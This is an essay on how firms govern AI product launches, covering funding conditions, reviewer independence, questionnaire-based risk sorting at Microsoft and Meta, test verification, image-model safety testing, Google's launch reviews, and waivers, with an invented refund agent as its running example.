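The model also assumes that the firm will carry out its threat. By month four, the firm has spent $3 million and its sales department has started promising the agent to customers. An executive choosing between an untested agent and no agent may well release the money, and a team that expects this will act as if waivers were common. A smaller penalty that the firm always imposes can work better than a large one that it usually waives. To deter the team, a $2 million penalty that the firm never waives requires a 40% chance of being caught, compared with 64% for a $5 million penalty that it waives for three-quarters of those caught.

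Teams respond to how likely they think it is that a release will be withheld, so a firm should tell all of them when it withholds one. The budget office lost some of this deterrent effect in 2001 when it refused to say which systems it had put on hold.

### Managers' pay

Withholding a budget affects managers only indirectly, so some firms also use pay. Microsoft did so for cybersecurity in 2024, after a series of breaches. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, a memo to Microsoft staff, chief executive Satya Nadella promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress towards security plans and milestones. HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024) reports that the company gave details in June. From 1 July, cybersecurity would make up one-third of the individual performance evaluation used for each senior leader's bonus. Microsoft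 also added security to employees' performance reviews.

The one-third share applies to only one part of the bonus, which is itself only one part of pay. A hypothetical executive might earn $10 million, including a $2 million bonus, half of which depends on individual performance. About $330,000, or 3% of total pay, would then depend on security. In the year to June 2024, before the new rule began, the board roughly halved Nadella's cash bonus at his request because of the security failures, but share awards still raised his total pay by 63%, to $79 million.

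Under the scheme, the board's compensation committee reviews each leader's security work and considers the opinion of an independent outside party, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*. This is sensible, because if the bonus depended on a count of incidents, leaders could improve their score by recording fewer of them. But with a yearly bonus, fraudsters may find a flaw in a refund agent long after its manager has been paid and moved on. A firm can deal with this by delaying part of the bonus for a year or two.

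### Who pays the reviewers

If the cost of testing sits in the refund team's budget, the team pays the people who test its agent, and testers who want to be hired again have a reason not to find too many problems. The firm can leave the cost in that budget but let the safety office choose the testers, sign their contract and receive their results first.

NASA faced this problem on a much larger scale. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme, which had to keep to a budget and a schedule, also controlled the technical requirements and the waivers from them. It also found that the programme funded the safety staff. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control the requirements, decide on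 all waivers and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers for particular systems. It later moved the authority to the engineering departments of its field centres, but kept the rule that a project shouldn't fund the engineers who judge it.

The board was concerned with decisions about requirements and flights, so its advice doesn't contradict OMB's warning about separate security budgets. A product team should pay to make its own product safe, because otherwise it will treat safety as somebody else's job. But the salaries of the people who judge that work should come from outside the team's budget. For the refund agent, the team would pay for the payment queue and the stop button, and the firm's central budget would pay the reviewer who decides whether both are good enough.

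The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, covers the most advanced models. Companies commit to giving the people who manage these models' risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's management body has to oversee how it allocates these resources. The executive who monitors the risks must not also be in charge of research or product development. The chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking.

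Including computing power is useful because a safety team can't test a large model without chips. But the commitment on resources sets no minimum, and a company could apparently meet it with reviewers paid by the product teams. The code is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

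### Teams that hide problems

A team that can lose $5 million by admitting a problem may not admit it. The American audits contain some evidence of this. Several project officials told GAO that they had filled in risk categories they thought irrelevant. The instructions allowed them to answer "not applicable", but they believed this might lower their score and cost them funding. OMB's first yearly review also found that technology chiefs and inspectors general had known of serious problems and not reported them, though OMB did not say why.

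A firm can reduce the temptation to hide failures by making the penalty for reporting one much smaller than the penalty for concealing it. Suppose the refund team finds in month three that one kind of false story fools the agent every time. If reporting this costs the team its $5 million, the team loses nothing by staying silent. If reporting costs only a $0.5 million repair, staying silent saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 10%. The firm should therefore take the release away from teams that conceal a failure, and let teams that report one repair it and retake the test. The budget office's instruction for 2004 worked somewhat like this, since agencies with weak systems could use their development money for repairs.

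If the firm always pays for repairs that teams report, a team can leave safety work out of its proposal to make its project look cheaper than rival projects, then report the problem once it has the money. The firm can prevent this by taking the cost of the repair out of the team's own budget for features. It also shouldn't rely on teams' reports alone when it can have outsiders run the tests.

### Small teams

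Conditions on funding are hardest on small teams, because much safety work costs the same whatever the size of the product. Testing with 3,000 impostors costs $0.3 million whether the agent's budget is $10 million or $1 million. If a small team risks losing $0.4 million for its next release by skipping the test, testing saves it money only when the chance of being caught is above 75%, so small teams also have the most reason to cheat. Delays hurt them more too, because a team of four may have nothing else to do while it waits for a decision, whereas a large team can move people to other work.

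The firm has reason not to excuse small teams from the expensive requirements, because the size of a team is a poor guide to the harm its product could do. Three engineers can build an agent that pays refunds to millions of customers. The EU's code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways but still requires them to manage the risk. For example, a smaller company can make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a large company needs a committee.

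Inside a large firm, the better remedy is to share the fixed costs. If the safety office keeps a permanent group of impostors and lends it to any team whose product handles money, the small team no longer has to spend $0.3 million. The safety office then has to decide which products need them.

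## Sorting thousands of AI products by risk

The firm with 400 product teams can't send trained impostors to all of them or examine every launch in depth. Suppose specialists need 60 hours for a full review, in which they read the design, check test results and question the team. Reviewing 1,200 launches a year would take 72,000 hours. If each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reviews, the firm needs 48 reviewers, and they would spend much of their time on low-risk products, such as a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes.

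Firms therefore start with risk sorting, which assigns each product a light or full review based on its likely risk. If one launch in ten gets the full 60 hours and the rest get two hours each, the work falls to 9,360 hours a year, enough for a little over six reviewers. The firm saves about 42 salaries, but nobody looks closely at 1,080 launches, some of which will involve dangerous products.

### Questions with factual answers

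Sorting usually begins with a short form. Factual questions such as "Can the product pay out money without an employee's approval?" work best because they have one right answer that somebody else can check. A team asked "Is your product high-risk?" will tend to say no, often sincerely. Software then assigns the product a route based on the answers. The invented firm might use five questions.

| Question | What a "yes" leads to |
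|---|---|
| Can the product pay out money, or change a customer's records, without an employee's approval? | Full review, with the shared group of impostors |
| Does it show people personal details, such as addresses or past orders? | Full review, with a privacy specialist |
| Does it help to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care? | Full review, with a lawyer |
| Can people under 18 open an account? | Full review, with a child-safety specialist |
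| Does it use a model, a kind of data or a power that no approved product has used? | A reviewer reads the design and chooses the route |

A team that answers "no" to all five questions gets a standard list of requirements, which the safety office writes once for everyone. The team must use a model the firm has already approved, leave the usual content filter on, keep a log of what the product does, and name someone who can switch it off. A reviewer spends two hours checking that the team has met these requirements. The refund agent gets a "yes" on the first two questions, so it goes to full review.

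The public evidence about sorting comes from launches at Microsoft and Meta. A firm should also use the same form at the funding gate, so that each team can budget for the tests it will need. The team should fill in the form again before launch, because ten months of development can change the answers.

### Microsoft's questions and its Sensitive Uses

Microsoft has replaced its 2022 rules with a rebuilt Responsible AI Standard that has two types of requirement, according to its 2026 transparency report. Core requirements apply to all AI models, platform services (tools developers use to build and run AI products) and applications, with a separate set for each of these layers. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations and remember them. When a new risk appears, the company can add a scenario without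 changing the other requirements. The layers should also save work, since reviewers who have examined a model thoroughly don't need to start again for each application that uses it.

Microsoft also changed how it sorts products. Employees answer what it calls "a small set of fact-based questions", and software directs them to the requirements that apply to their product. The company says it added quality checks on the results but doesn't explain how they work. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review, or about ten every working day. About 30% involved agents.

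More than 450 cases in the same year went to the Sensitive Uses program, in which the company's central Office of Responsible AI works with the product team. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could lead to any of these:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first
- significant physical or psychological injury
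- a restriction of people's human rights, as with cameras that could discourage public assembly

The program has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in that one year. At most, about 18% of Microsoft's 2,500 generative AI cases got the closer look. The share is probably lower, because some of the 450 probably involved other kinds of AI, but Microsoft doesn't give the overlap. When the company deploys other firms' applications, it also forbids certain restricted uses outright, so it refuses a team with one of these instead of reviewing the case.

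An engineer could easily decide that none of the three criteria applies to the refund agent, since losing a $60 refund hardly changes anyone's life opportunities. But a customer's violent former partner could pose as her to find out where she now lives, which is foreseeable misuse and could end in serious injury. The engineer may not think of this, but will know immediately whether the agent can read out an address. Microsoft seems to have seen this difficulty, since it says it is translating its criteria and the law's "high-risk" categories into concrete policies that teams can apply consistently.

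Staff outside the central office do much of the reviewing. Each of Microsoft's divisions has a vice-president and a lead responsible for the standard, and below them a network of "responsible AI champions" who work in the product groups. A Microsoft article describes the routine in its IT division, which had more than 80 AI projects under way. A team registers its project in an internal tool at the design stage. Some answers trigger extra requirements, for example if the team plans to publish the project outside the company. Before release, the team fills in a longer assessment covering the project's data, possible harms and safeguards. Champions review the assessments, and central experts in security, privacy and responsible AI join them for sensitive uses and anything with generative AI.

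Champions know the products far better than a central office could, and a firm can add them without building a large new department. But they are colleagues of the people they review and work under the same vice-president, who wants the product launched. On the registration form, the team names the champion who should review its project. If this gives teams a real choice, some will learn which champion is easygoing, so the tool should assign one.

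Microsoft's account of its release reviews doesn't include the number of products that reviewers refused, delayed or changed. It describes a few products whose teams added safeguards, and Microsoft went on to release all of them. The 2,500 and the 450 therefore measure activity, and they would be the same whether the reviews stopped fifty bad launches or never altered a product. Microsoft could show the difference by adding the missing count to next year's report.

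### Meta hands the first look to software

For years, people at Meta reviewed nearly every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, to minors and to public debate, partly because of an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A feature couldn't launch until they approved it. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the broadcaster NPR, described internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the team could decide whether to request a review.

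Current and former employees were worried. One former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and so more harm that nobody prevents in advance. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, including how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He objected only to pushing automation too far. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it. The critics were predicting the effects of a system that was only just starting. Krieger had left three years earlier, but the incentives he described don't depend on how good the software is.

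Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed it considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which do not seem low-risk. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He explained that staff had identified decisions that could be written as rules in advance, such as those for deleting data, and that software would apply those rules. Anything the software flagged, or that the rules didn't cover, would go to a person. He did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision.

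Sherman's distinction matters because an auditor can read a written rule and predict how it will treat the next thousand products, which is much harder with a language model's judgement. But a written rule still depends on the answers the product team gives. A rule about teenagers' locations won't help if the team doesn't mention that its feature shows them. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the American privacy group EPIC, raises the broader objection that assessing risk takes expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. This objection is strong for new products but weak for routine changes, such as those to a settings menu.

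In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on The New York Times. Shibu reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that technology could now handle routine work there. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products of high or novel risk. A compliance analyst cautioned in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* that the public parts of the memo referred to automation, which needn't mean AI, and that Meta may just have tidied up a messy process.

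By March 2026 the company was openly enthusiastic about AI's role in risk review. Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that it does tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that manual work should be "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in forms that used to take experts hours, finds the applicable legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. In most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check the result.

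Problems caught while the code is being written take less work to fix, which is also the advantage of a funding gate over a launch gate. It is unclear whether a person reviews a low-risk product before launch. The October account had people auditing afterwards, and Protti's double-checking could mean every case or a sample. He writes of "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures, such as how many problems the audits found or how often an expert overruled the software.

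### How many risky products get through

Suppose 60 of the invented firm's 1,200 launches are truly high-risk and sorting misses 15% of them. Nine then go through the light route, where a reviewer with two hours will probably not notice anything. The other 51 are among the 120 full reviews, so 69 full reviews go to products that didn't need one. Those 69 reviews take up the time of fewer than three reviewers.

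No company has published the figure for its AI products, so the nearest evidence on whether 15% is realistic comes from software that predicts which code changes will cause a serious failure. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested such a score on Meta's past records. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of those that caused severe faults. Holding back 10% would have caught 27.9%, and holding back half would have caught 84.6%. A language model trained on past failures caught about one and a half times as many at the 10% level. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents.

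If the firm sorted its launches no better than this, it would get the following results.

| Quality of sorting | Launches in full review | High-risk launches missed, out of 60 | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's basic code score, 2024 | 5% | 49 | 4 |
| Meta's basic code score, 2024 | 10% | 43 | 6 |
| Meta's basic code score, 2024 | 50% | 9 | 25 |
| Meta's code score, 2026 | 10% | 24 | 6 |

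With the 2024 score, the firm could limit its misses to nine launches, but it would need 25 reviewers instead of six. A model for Prime Video, Amazon's video service, did better. It found 79% of risky changes in data from 2024, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), but its developers had not yet tried it during a live event.

A questionnaire might well miss fewer than 15% of risky products, because it's easier to foresee that an agent with access to the payment system could lose money than to predict which of a thousand similar code edits will crash a server. But a company learns within hours that an edit has crashed a server and can correct the edit's score, whereas it may never learn that a chatbot gave a few hundred people bad medical advice. A firm shouldn't assume its miss rate is low if it doesn't measure it.

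Measuring how many high-risk launches take the light route requires a lot of reviewing. The firm could pick 5% of its 1,080 light-route launches at random each year, which is 54, and give each a full review afterwards. That would take about two more reviewers, and the sample would have only a 37% chance of including any of the nine high-risk launches on that route. If the auditors found none, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5.6% of light-route launches are high-risk. But that limit is about 60 launches, as many high-risk launches as the whole firm has in a year. The auditors would find more by choosing products with millions of users, or with access to money or personal data, and keeping a small random sample to catch risks they didn't expect.

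A good safety record in the light route isn't conclusive either. Changes that go through Meta's automated code review cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But Meta selects these changes because they look safe, so they would have done well under almost any review. Adams and colleagues don't present the comparison as proof of causation.

Meta's method, which ranks changes and lets the safest share through, has another weakness. If a firm always sends the riskiest 10% of launches to full review, the number of full reviews stays the same even when its products become more dangerous. Suppose half the teams start building agents that spend money. The reviewers will still see 120 launches, and most of the agents will go through the light route. Under a rule such as "every product that can pay out money gets a full review", the reviewers would get more work, and the firm would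 have to hire more of them or explain why it won't.

### Who fills in the form

The product team knows its product best, but it also has the most to gain from a wrong answer on the form. A full review might delay the launch by three weeks, and the team could avoid one by writing "the agent helps staff with refunds" rather than "the agent issues refunds." Having reviewers fill in the form would remove that temptation, but they would need to interview every team. At two hours each, 1,200 interviews would take 2,400 hours, or a year's work for more than one and a half reviewers.

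Meta uses AI to draft much of the paperwork. The AI isn't under pressure to meet a launch date, and it will read a long design document in full. But the product team writes that document, so anything left out of it will also be missing from the form. The team may also accept a draft containing errors that favour the team.

It's better to check the answers against records the team doesn't control. The firm's payment system lists the programs that may send payments, and its customer database lists those that may read addresses. If the team wrote on the form that the refund agent can't pay out money, but the agent is on the first list, software can spot the contradiction in a second and block the launch. This works for every question about access, and equally well whether or not the team is honest. These records can't show whether the product will upset a teenager, so reviewers should spend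 their interviews on questions like that.

### When a change reopens the review

Products keep changing after launch. If each of the 400 products changes once a week, that makes 20,800 changes a year, and spending even two hours on each change would occupy 28 reviewers. The workload is also growing. Adams and colleagues report that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that a reviewer looked at within 24 hours fell.

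Microsoft's 2022 standard calls for a fresh assessment after changes such as a new intended use. These triggers are sensible, but an AI product can change a great deal without meeting any of them. If the refund team replaces the model inside its agent, the purpose stays the same, but the 3,000 test conversations came from the old model. A new model should therefore reopen the review, at least to repeat the tests. The review should also reopen when the product gains new access to data or money, gets a new group of users, or loses a safeguard the reviewers relied on, but not for a minor change such as a friendlier greeting.

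Gradual changes are harder to catch. If an employee must approve refunds above $200, the refund team might raise that limit to $240, then $290, then $350, and each step would look minor. The form should therefore compare the product with the version reviewers last approved, not with last week's.

A firm can also give some credit for a good record, as Meta does with its code. Meta's engineers store sets of instructions, each telling an AI agent how to make one type of edit across many files. Changes from a set can skip human review only if the set has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed its changes. Meta also caps how many changes each set can make in a day. A product team with a clean year could likewise get the light route for small changes, with a cap to keep it from splitting a large change into many small ones. Large changes shouldn't qualify,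 because a clean year is poor evidence about a change unlike any the team has made before.

### When a person has to decide

Meta promises that people will review "high or novel" risks, but someone first has to notice that a risk is novel. The people who write a questionnaire think of the products they have already seen, and a model that learns from past incidents has the same limitation. Sorting is therefore least reliable for the products that most need human review. Microsoft has a separate program to study new abilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before it has formal rules for them. A firm can also define novelty in factual terms, as the fifth question in the table does, so that software can check for it by comparing a product's models, data and powers with those of every product the firm has approved.

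Products on some subjects should go to a human reviewer however safe they look. Meta never lets software alone approve changes to open-source code or to code that falls under the US law on financial reporting. The invented firm could keep a similar list for children, medical advice and payments. Reviewers would then see some harmless products, which is acceptable where a mistake could ruin someone's life.

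Under the plan that Allyn and Bond described, Meta's product teams could ask for a human review, but a team in a hurry won't often do so. The invented firm should let anybody move a launch up to full review, including a junior engineer on the team or a salesperson who has heard a worrying question from a customer. Only a reviewer from outside the team should be able to move it down, with a signed, written reason. If the form has sent a harmless product to full review, the reviewer can usually see this in the first hour and save the firm the other 59.

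## Reviewing the evidence and approving a launch

The sorting form sent the refund agent to a full review, so a reviewer now has about 60 hours to decide whether it can launch. She reads the team's documents, checks the tests and compares each result with the requirement executives approved ten months earlier. The team can appeal her decision.

### What the team submits

The file should contain the approved requirements, the impact assessment, the test results, a list of known problems and the exact version of the agent that the team wants to launch. Teams easily overlook the version, but if they tested version 41 and plan to launch version 44, the test results are for a different product.

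The first page of Microsoft's published impact assessment template has fields for the authors, the reviewers, the date of the last update and a revision history, so later readers can see who changed what. The company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal tool that brings together the requirements of its standard. Reviewers can use such a tool to spot missing documents before they start reading.

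Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, also asks teams how confident they are. The teams answer open questions and mark their work red, yellow or green, with labels such as "Feels good" and "Needs work". Atlassian's *Translating principles to practice* explains that the aim is not to get all greens. Staff read every completed form by hand, and the company admits this won't work at a larger scale. Reviewers can start with the yellow marks, but they have to check the greens too, because a team may have missed a problem.

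### Checking the tests

The safety office ran the impostor test with its own testers, and the agent resisted all 3,000 attempts. The refund team ran the test on old complaints itself and reports that the agent refused 36 of 2,000 valid claims, just under the limit of 40.

The reviewer repeats this test with 500 valid complaints that the team has never seen. The agent refuses 19 of them, or 3.8%, compared with 1.8% in the original test. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Nobody has cheated, but the engineers had used the same 2,000 complaints for months and fixed each one the agent got wrong. Many of those fixes didn't help with other complaints. A safety office should therefore keep some test cases that product teams never see.

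Repeating a test is less useful when failures are rare. If the agent paid one impostor in 1,000, another 300 conversations would have only a 26% chance of including such a payment. The reviewer would do better to read a sample of the original 3,000 conversations and check that the testers told different stories.

Reviewers can't repeat every test, so it matters who ran them. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a central "red team" attacks the company's highest-risk systems before release, as a malicious user would. It works independently of the product teams, which also run their own attacks. Microsoft reports that the central team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The company has about 2,500 generative AI cases a year, so most of them probably reached their reviewers without a test by this team.

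### Microsoft's image models

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of the testing behind two releases. MAI-Image-1 (autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (spring 2026) are models that turn written descriptions into pictures. The developers were most concerned about explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They removed harmful material from the training data and then tested the first model in five steps:

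1. They ran the model without any filters. Hostile prompts produced a limited set of harmful images.
2. They switched on filters that screen both the request and the finished picture. These worked well but missed some unusual cases.
3. They tried the company's own collection of hostile prompts. A few images needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
4. They ran the improved system on a public benchmark. It blocked additional images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.
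5. They reviewed child safety and found that the model could draw children nobody had asked for, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the system more sensitive.

After the last change, the system wrongly blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft accepted this because the possible harm to children was so serious.

Filters of this kind typically give each picture a score and block those above a threshold. Suppose that out of a million pictures, 100 show a child in a worrying situation. At the old threshold, the filter catches 90 of these and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless pictures. At a stricter one, it catches 98 and wrongly blocks 10,000. (These figures are invented, as Microsoft doesn't give the real ones.) The stricter filter therefore blocks 1,125 more harmless pictures for each extra worrying one it catches. Most people would accept that to protect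 children, but few would accept it to keep beer bottles out of party scenes.

The second model used the same basic filters, and people also reviewed more than 2,000 of its images. They found very few possible problems, all ambiguous, such as an image of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Further tests suggested that these images appeared at random. Microsoft rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

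If a review of 2,000 images finds no clearly unsafe ones, the rate of unsafe images is probably below about 0.15%. But at a million images a day, a rate of 0.15% would still mean 1,500 unsafe images daily, so a manual review of this size can't justify a release on its own. It can show that the filters have no common, obvious fault. Microsoft also ran separate central tests before offering the second model to outside developers on its Foundry platform, and added safeguards afterwards, including stricter filters for images of children.

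The case study doesn't compare the test results with requirements. It reports that the remaining problems were few and ambiguous, but not how many Microsoft would have accepted, or whether anyone had set that limit before the tests began. A team that sees its results before setting a limit can easily persuade itself that they are good enough.

### Four possible decisions

A reviewer can approve a launch, approve it with conditions, send it back for more work, or refuse it. The refund agent has met three of its four requirements. It resisted the impostors, sent none of the 500 large refunds without an employee's approval, and stopped paying within five minutes in every drill. But it refuses 3.8% of valid claims, which is over the 2% limit.

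The reviewer can't approve the agent as it stands. Rejecting it would also be wrong, because a firm should reject a product only when no repair the team can offer would make it acceptable. She could send the agent back for a month, or let it launch on condition that an employee checks each of its refusals before the customer hears of it, while the engineers fix the fault.

Under that last option, the team may have to meet the conditions before launch or be allowed to meet them afterwards. A condition due before launch is unfinished work. If the team can meet it afterwards, the firm is launching with a requirement unmet, and the reviewer should record a waiver even if the form calls it a condition. Otherwise a firm can report that it grants no waivers while it approves half its products "with conditions".

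A reviewer can also limit who gets the product. In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, only to selected adults in the United States, because its pre-release research had covered similar people. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, spent about two months in an early-access programme before its general release in June. The refund agent could start by handling 5% of complaints. A short trial would provide little evidence about failures that happen once in 1,000 attempts, but it would show which stories real fraudsters try.

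### Appeals and the record

Reviewers make mistakes, so a team needs a way to appeal. If the team disputes the facts, perhaps because it thinks the 500 new complaints were unusually hard, another specialist can repeat the test. If it accepts the facts but thinks the risk is worth taking, an executive who isn't responsible for the product's sales or launch date should decide.

An executive who overrules the reviewer should sign a waiver and leave her finding unchanged. The record then shows that the agent failed a requirement and that a named person accepted the failure. If the executive has the finding changed to "met", the reviewer's name will be on a decision she opposed, and nobody will know to check whether the fault was fixed.

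The record should also be easy to search. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes how the company's reviewers used earlier decisions as precedents. This saves time and helps a firm treat similar products alike, but only if reviewers can find those decisions and the reasons for them.

### Google's launch checklists

Google was reviewing launches long before it had an AI policy. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), describes how a few experienced engineers volunteered to advise product teams before launches. In 2004 the company created a small full-time team, the Launch Coordination Engineers, who could approve a launch as safe. "Safe" mostly meant that the servers would keep running, so the chapter is evidence about how to run reviews, not about how to prevent harm to people.

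The engineers used a checklist that paired questions with actions. For example, if a user could abuse the service, the team had to use a shared tool to limit each user's requests. An average of five engineers handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years. One of them handled 350, or about two a week. New engineers needed about six months of training to understand the reasons behind the questions, even though the questions looked simple.

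The launch checklist kept growing, and at one point a vice-president had to approve each new question. Later the engineers required evidence that a question mattered, ideally from a past launch disaster, and every instruction had to be practical. These requirements are a good way to keep a checklist short. For AI products, though, a firm should also accept evidence from near misses and other companies' failures, so that it can add a question before its own product hurts somebody.

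By 2008, 30% of Google's launch reviews were for low-risk launches, which got an almost trivial checklist. Even so, the difficulty of launching a small service there had become "a legend" by 2009. *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) describes how the company later turned the checklist into a self-service tool that other teams reused.

### Google's AI reviews, then and now

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. Six months later, it described three groups that applied them: a responsible innovation team for the first assessment, senior experts from across the company, and a council of senior executives. The system had grown by 2022. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval as the possible results. The Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision on applications that might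 affect several products, but its members included product and business leaders, who may have had their own launches to protect.

Reviewers seem to have rarely stopped anything outright. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports hundreds of reviews that year, most of which ended in approval on the condition that the team apply the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA, a conversational model, went through eleven reviews.

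The same report describes a rare public example of a product that Google held back. Imagen, like MAI-Image-1, made pictures from text. Reviewers worried about faked photographs of real people, so at first even Google's own staff couldn't use it to generate people. Testers complained, especially since other companies' models allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could recognise photorealistic ones well enough to block them, and Google relaxed its internal rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. But Imagen still tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes in pictures of professions, and the company decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards. Reviews should work this way, with each restriction staying in place until evidence supports loosening it.

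Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that reviews more than doubled to over 500 in 2023 and covered every generative AI project. The company was also merging this work into its general system for managing business risks. Soon afterwards, the responsible innovation team lost its leader, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that 90% of the team moved to the trust and safety department.

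Today Google reviews models and applications separately. A council of senior managers and members of its parent company's board also advises on the long-term risks of highly capable AI. Google's 2026 description of its launch forums doesn't mention the old review council or list the possible decisions. Outsiders can therefore learn less about how Google decides on AI launches than they could in 2022.

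### What people on review boards say

Most of what companies publish about their reviews comes from the people in charge of them. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) instead interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, mostly in technical jobs. Eight worked in industry, and the rest in universities, government and nonprofits. Eight of the 17 had a review board at their organisation. Five of these boards, three in health care and two in finance, could stop a project, but the only board at a technology company could not.

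Approval times varied widely. An interviewee in finance said low-risk approvals could be nearly instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health care said full approval of a tool that works with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

Almost none of the interviewees could say what success would look like for a review board. Boards counted reviews, approvals and registered tools, but no interviewee could say what number would be good. One suggested judging success by a strong brand and the absence of lawsuits. A board that prevents a disaster has no visible result to show for it, and one interviewee said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to be fired because they scored badly on ordinary performance measures. Two others wanted to count the mistakes their boards caught. That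 would be better than counting meetings, but the number would fall both when teams improved and when the board became careless. A firm could tell which had happened by occasionally giving its reviewers a file with a known fault.

Ten interviewees thought AI reviews work best as part of an organisation's existing controls, which gives some support to Google's merger. But Hadley and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal contacts and at a conference on fairness in AI. Their study is a useful description of eight boards, but it can't show which kind works because it didn't compare their results.

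### Who should decide

Four of the interviewees worked at organisations where one person could approve an algorithm. This was fast and made responsibility clear, but the drawbacks included too much work for one person, gaps in their knowledge, conflicts of interest, and disruption when they left. Hadley and colleagues prefer a committee, because a mixed group of experts avoids many of these problems.

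A committee creates other problems. After a bad launch, each member of a twelve-person committee can say that he relied on the other eleven. Under majority voting, the one person who understands payment fraud can lose by eleven votes to one. Requiring unanimity prevents her from being outvoted, but it also lets any member block a launch over a subject he knows nothing about.

The third possibility is to give each specialist a veto, as Google does when it requires every approver's consent to release open-source code. Then nobody can outvote the fraud specialist. But each added veto makes it more likely that a good product will be blocked. If six specialists each wrongly refuse 5% of good products, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 26% of good products. Specialists also have little reason to approve a launch, because people will blame them for a bad one and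 seldom for a late one.

A large firm can combine the three. Each specialist can veto a launch, but only if the product fails a written requirement in her own field. The privacy specialist, for example, can't block the refund agent over its tone. One executive outside the product's chain of command signs the overall decision, and only that executive can override a veto, by granting a waiver. A committee meets only when a product raises a question that no requirement covers, and its answer becomes a new requirement. For the most capable models, where one mistake could affect millions of people, a firm may want more than one signature.

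### How waivers should work

Suppose the executive lets the refund agent launch while it still refuses too many valid claims. The waiver should name the customer service director as its owner, because she is responsible for that requirement and has to get the fault fixed. It should explain that the launch is allowed because an employee can catch these mistakes before they reach the customer. It should also describe this temporary protection and the staff time it requires. If the agent refuses 150 claims a day and each takes four minutes to check, employees will spend ten hours a day on the checks.

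The waiver also needs an expiry date, say 60 days after launch. If the agent still fails the test on that date, the software should automatically return all complaints to employees unless the executive signs a renewal. A reminder email isn't enough, because the team can ignore it. Someone more senior should have to sign each successive renewal, so that a team can't quietly turn a two-month exception into a permanent one.

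Somebody above the executive should see how many waivers the firm grants. Large technology companies don't appear to publish this number. The nearest public precedent is at Google, where launch engineers had to tell those affected what might fail, and how likely it was, whenever a team cut corners to launch sooner. Those warnings covered one launch at a time, whereas a total shows senior executives whether exceptions are becoming normal.

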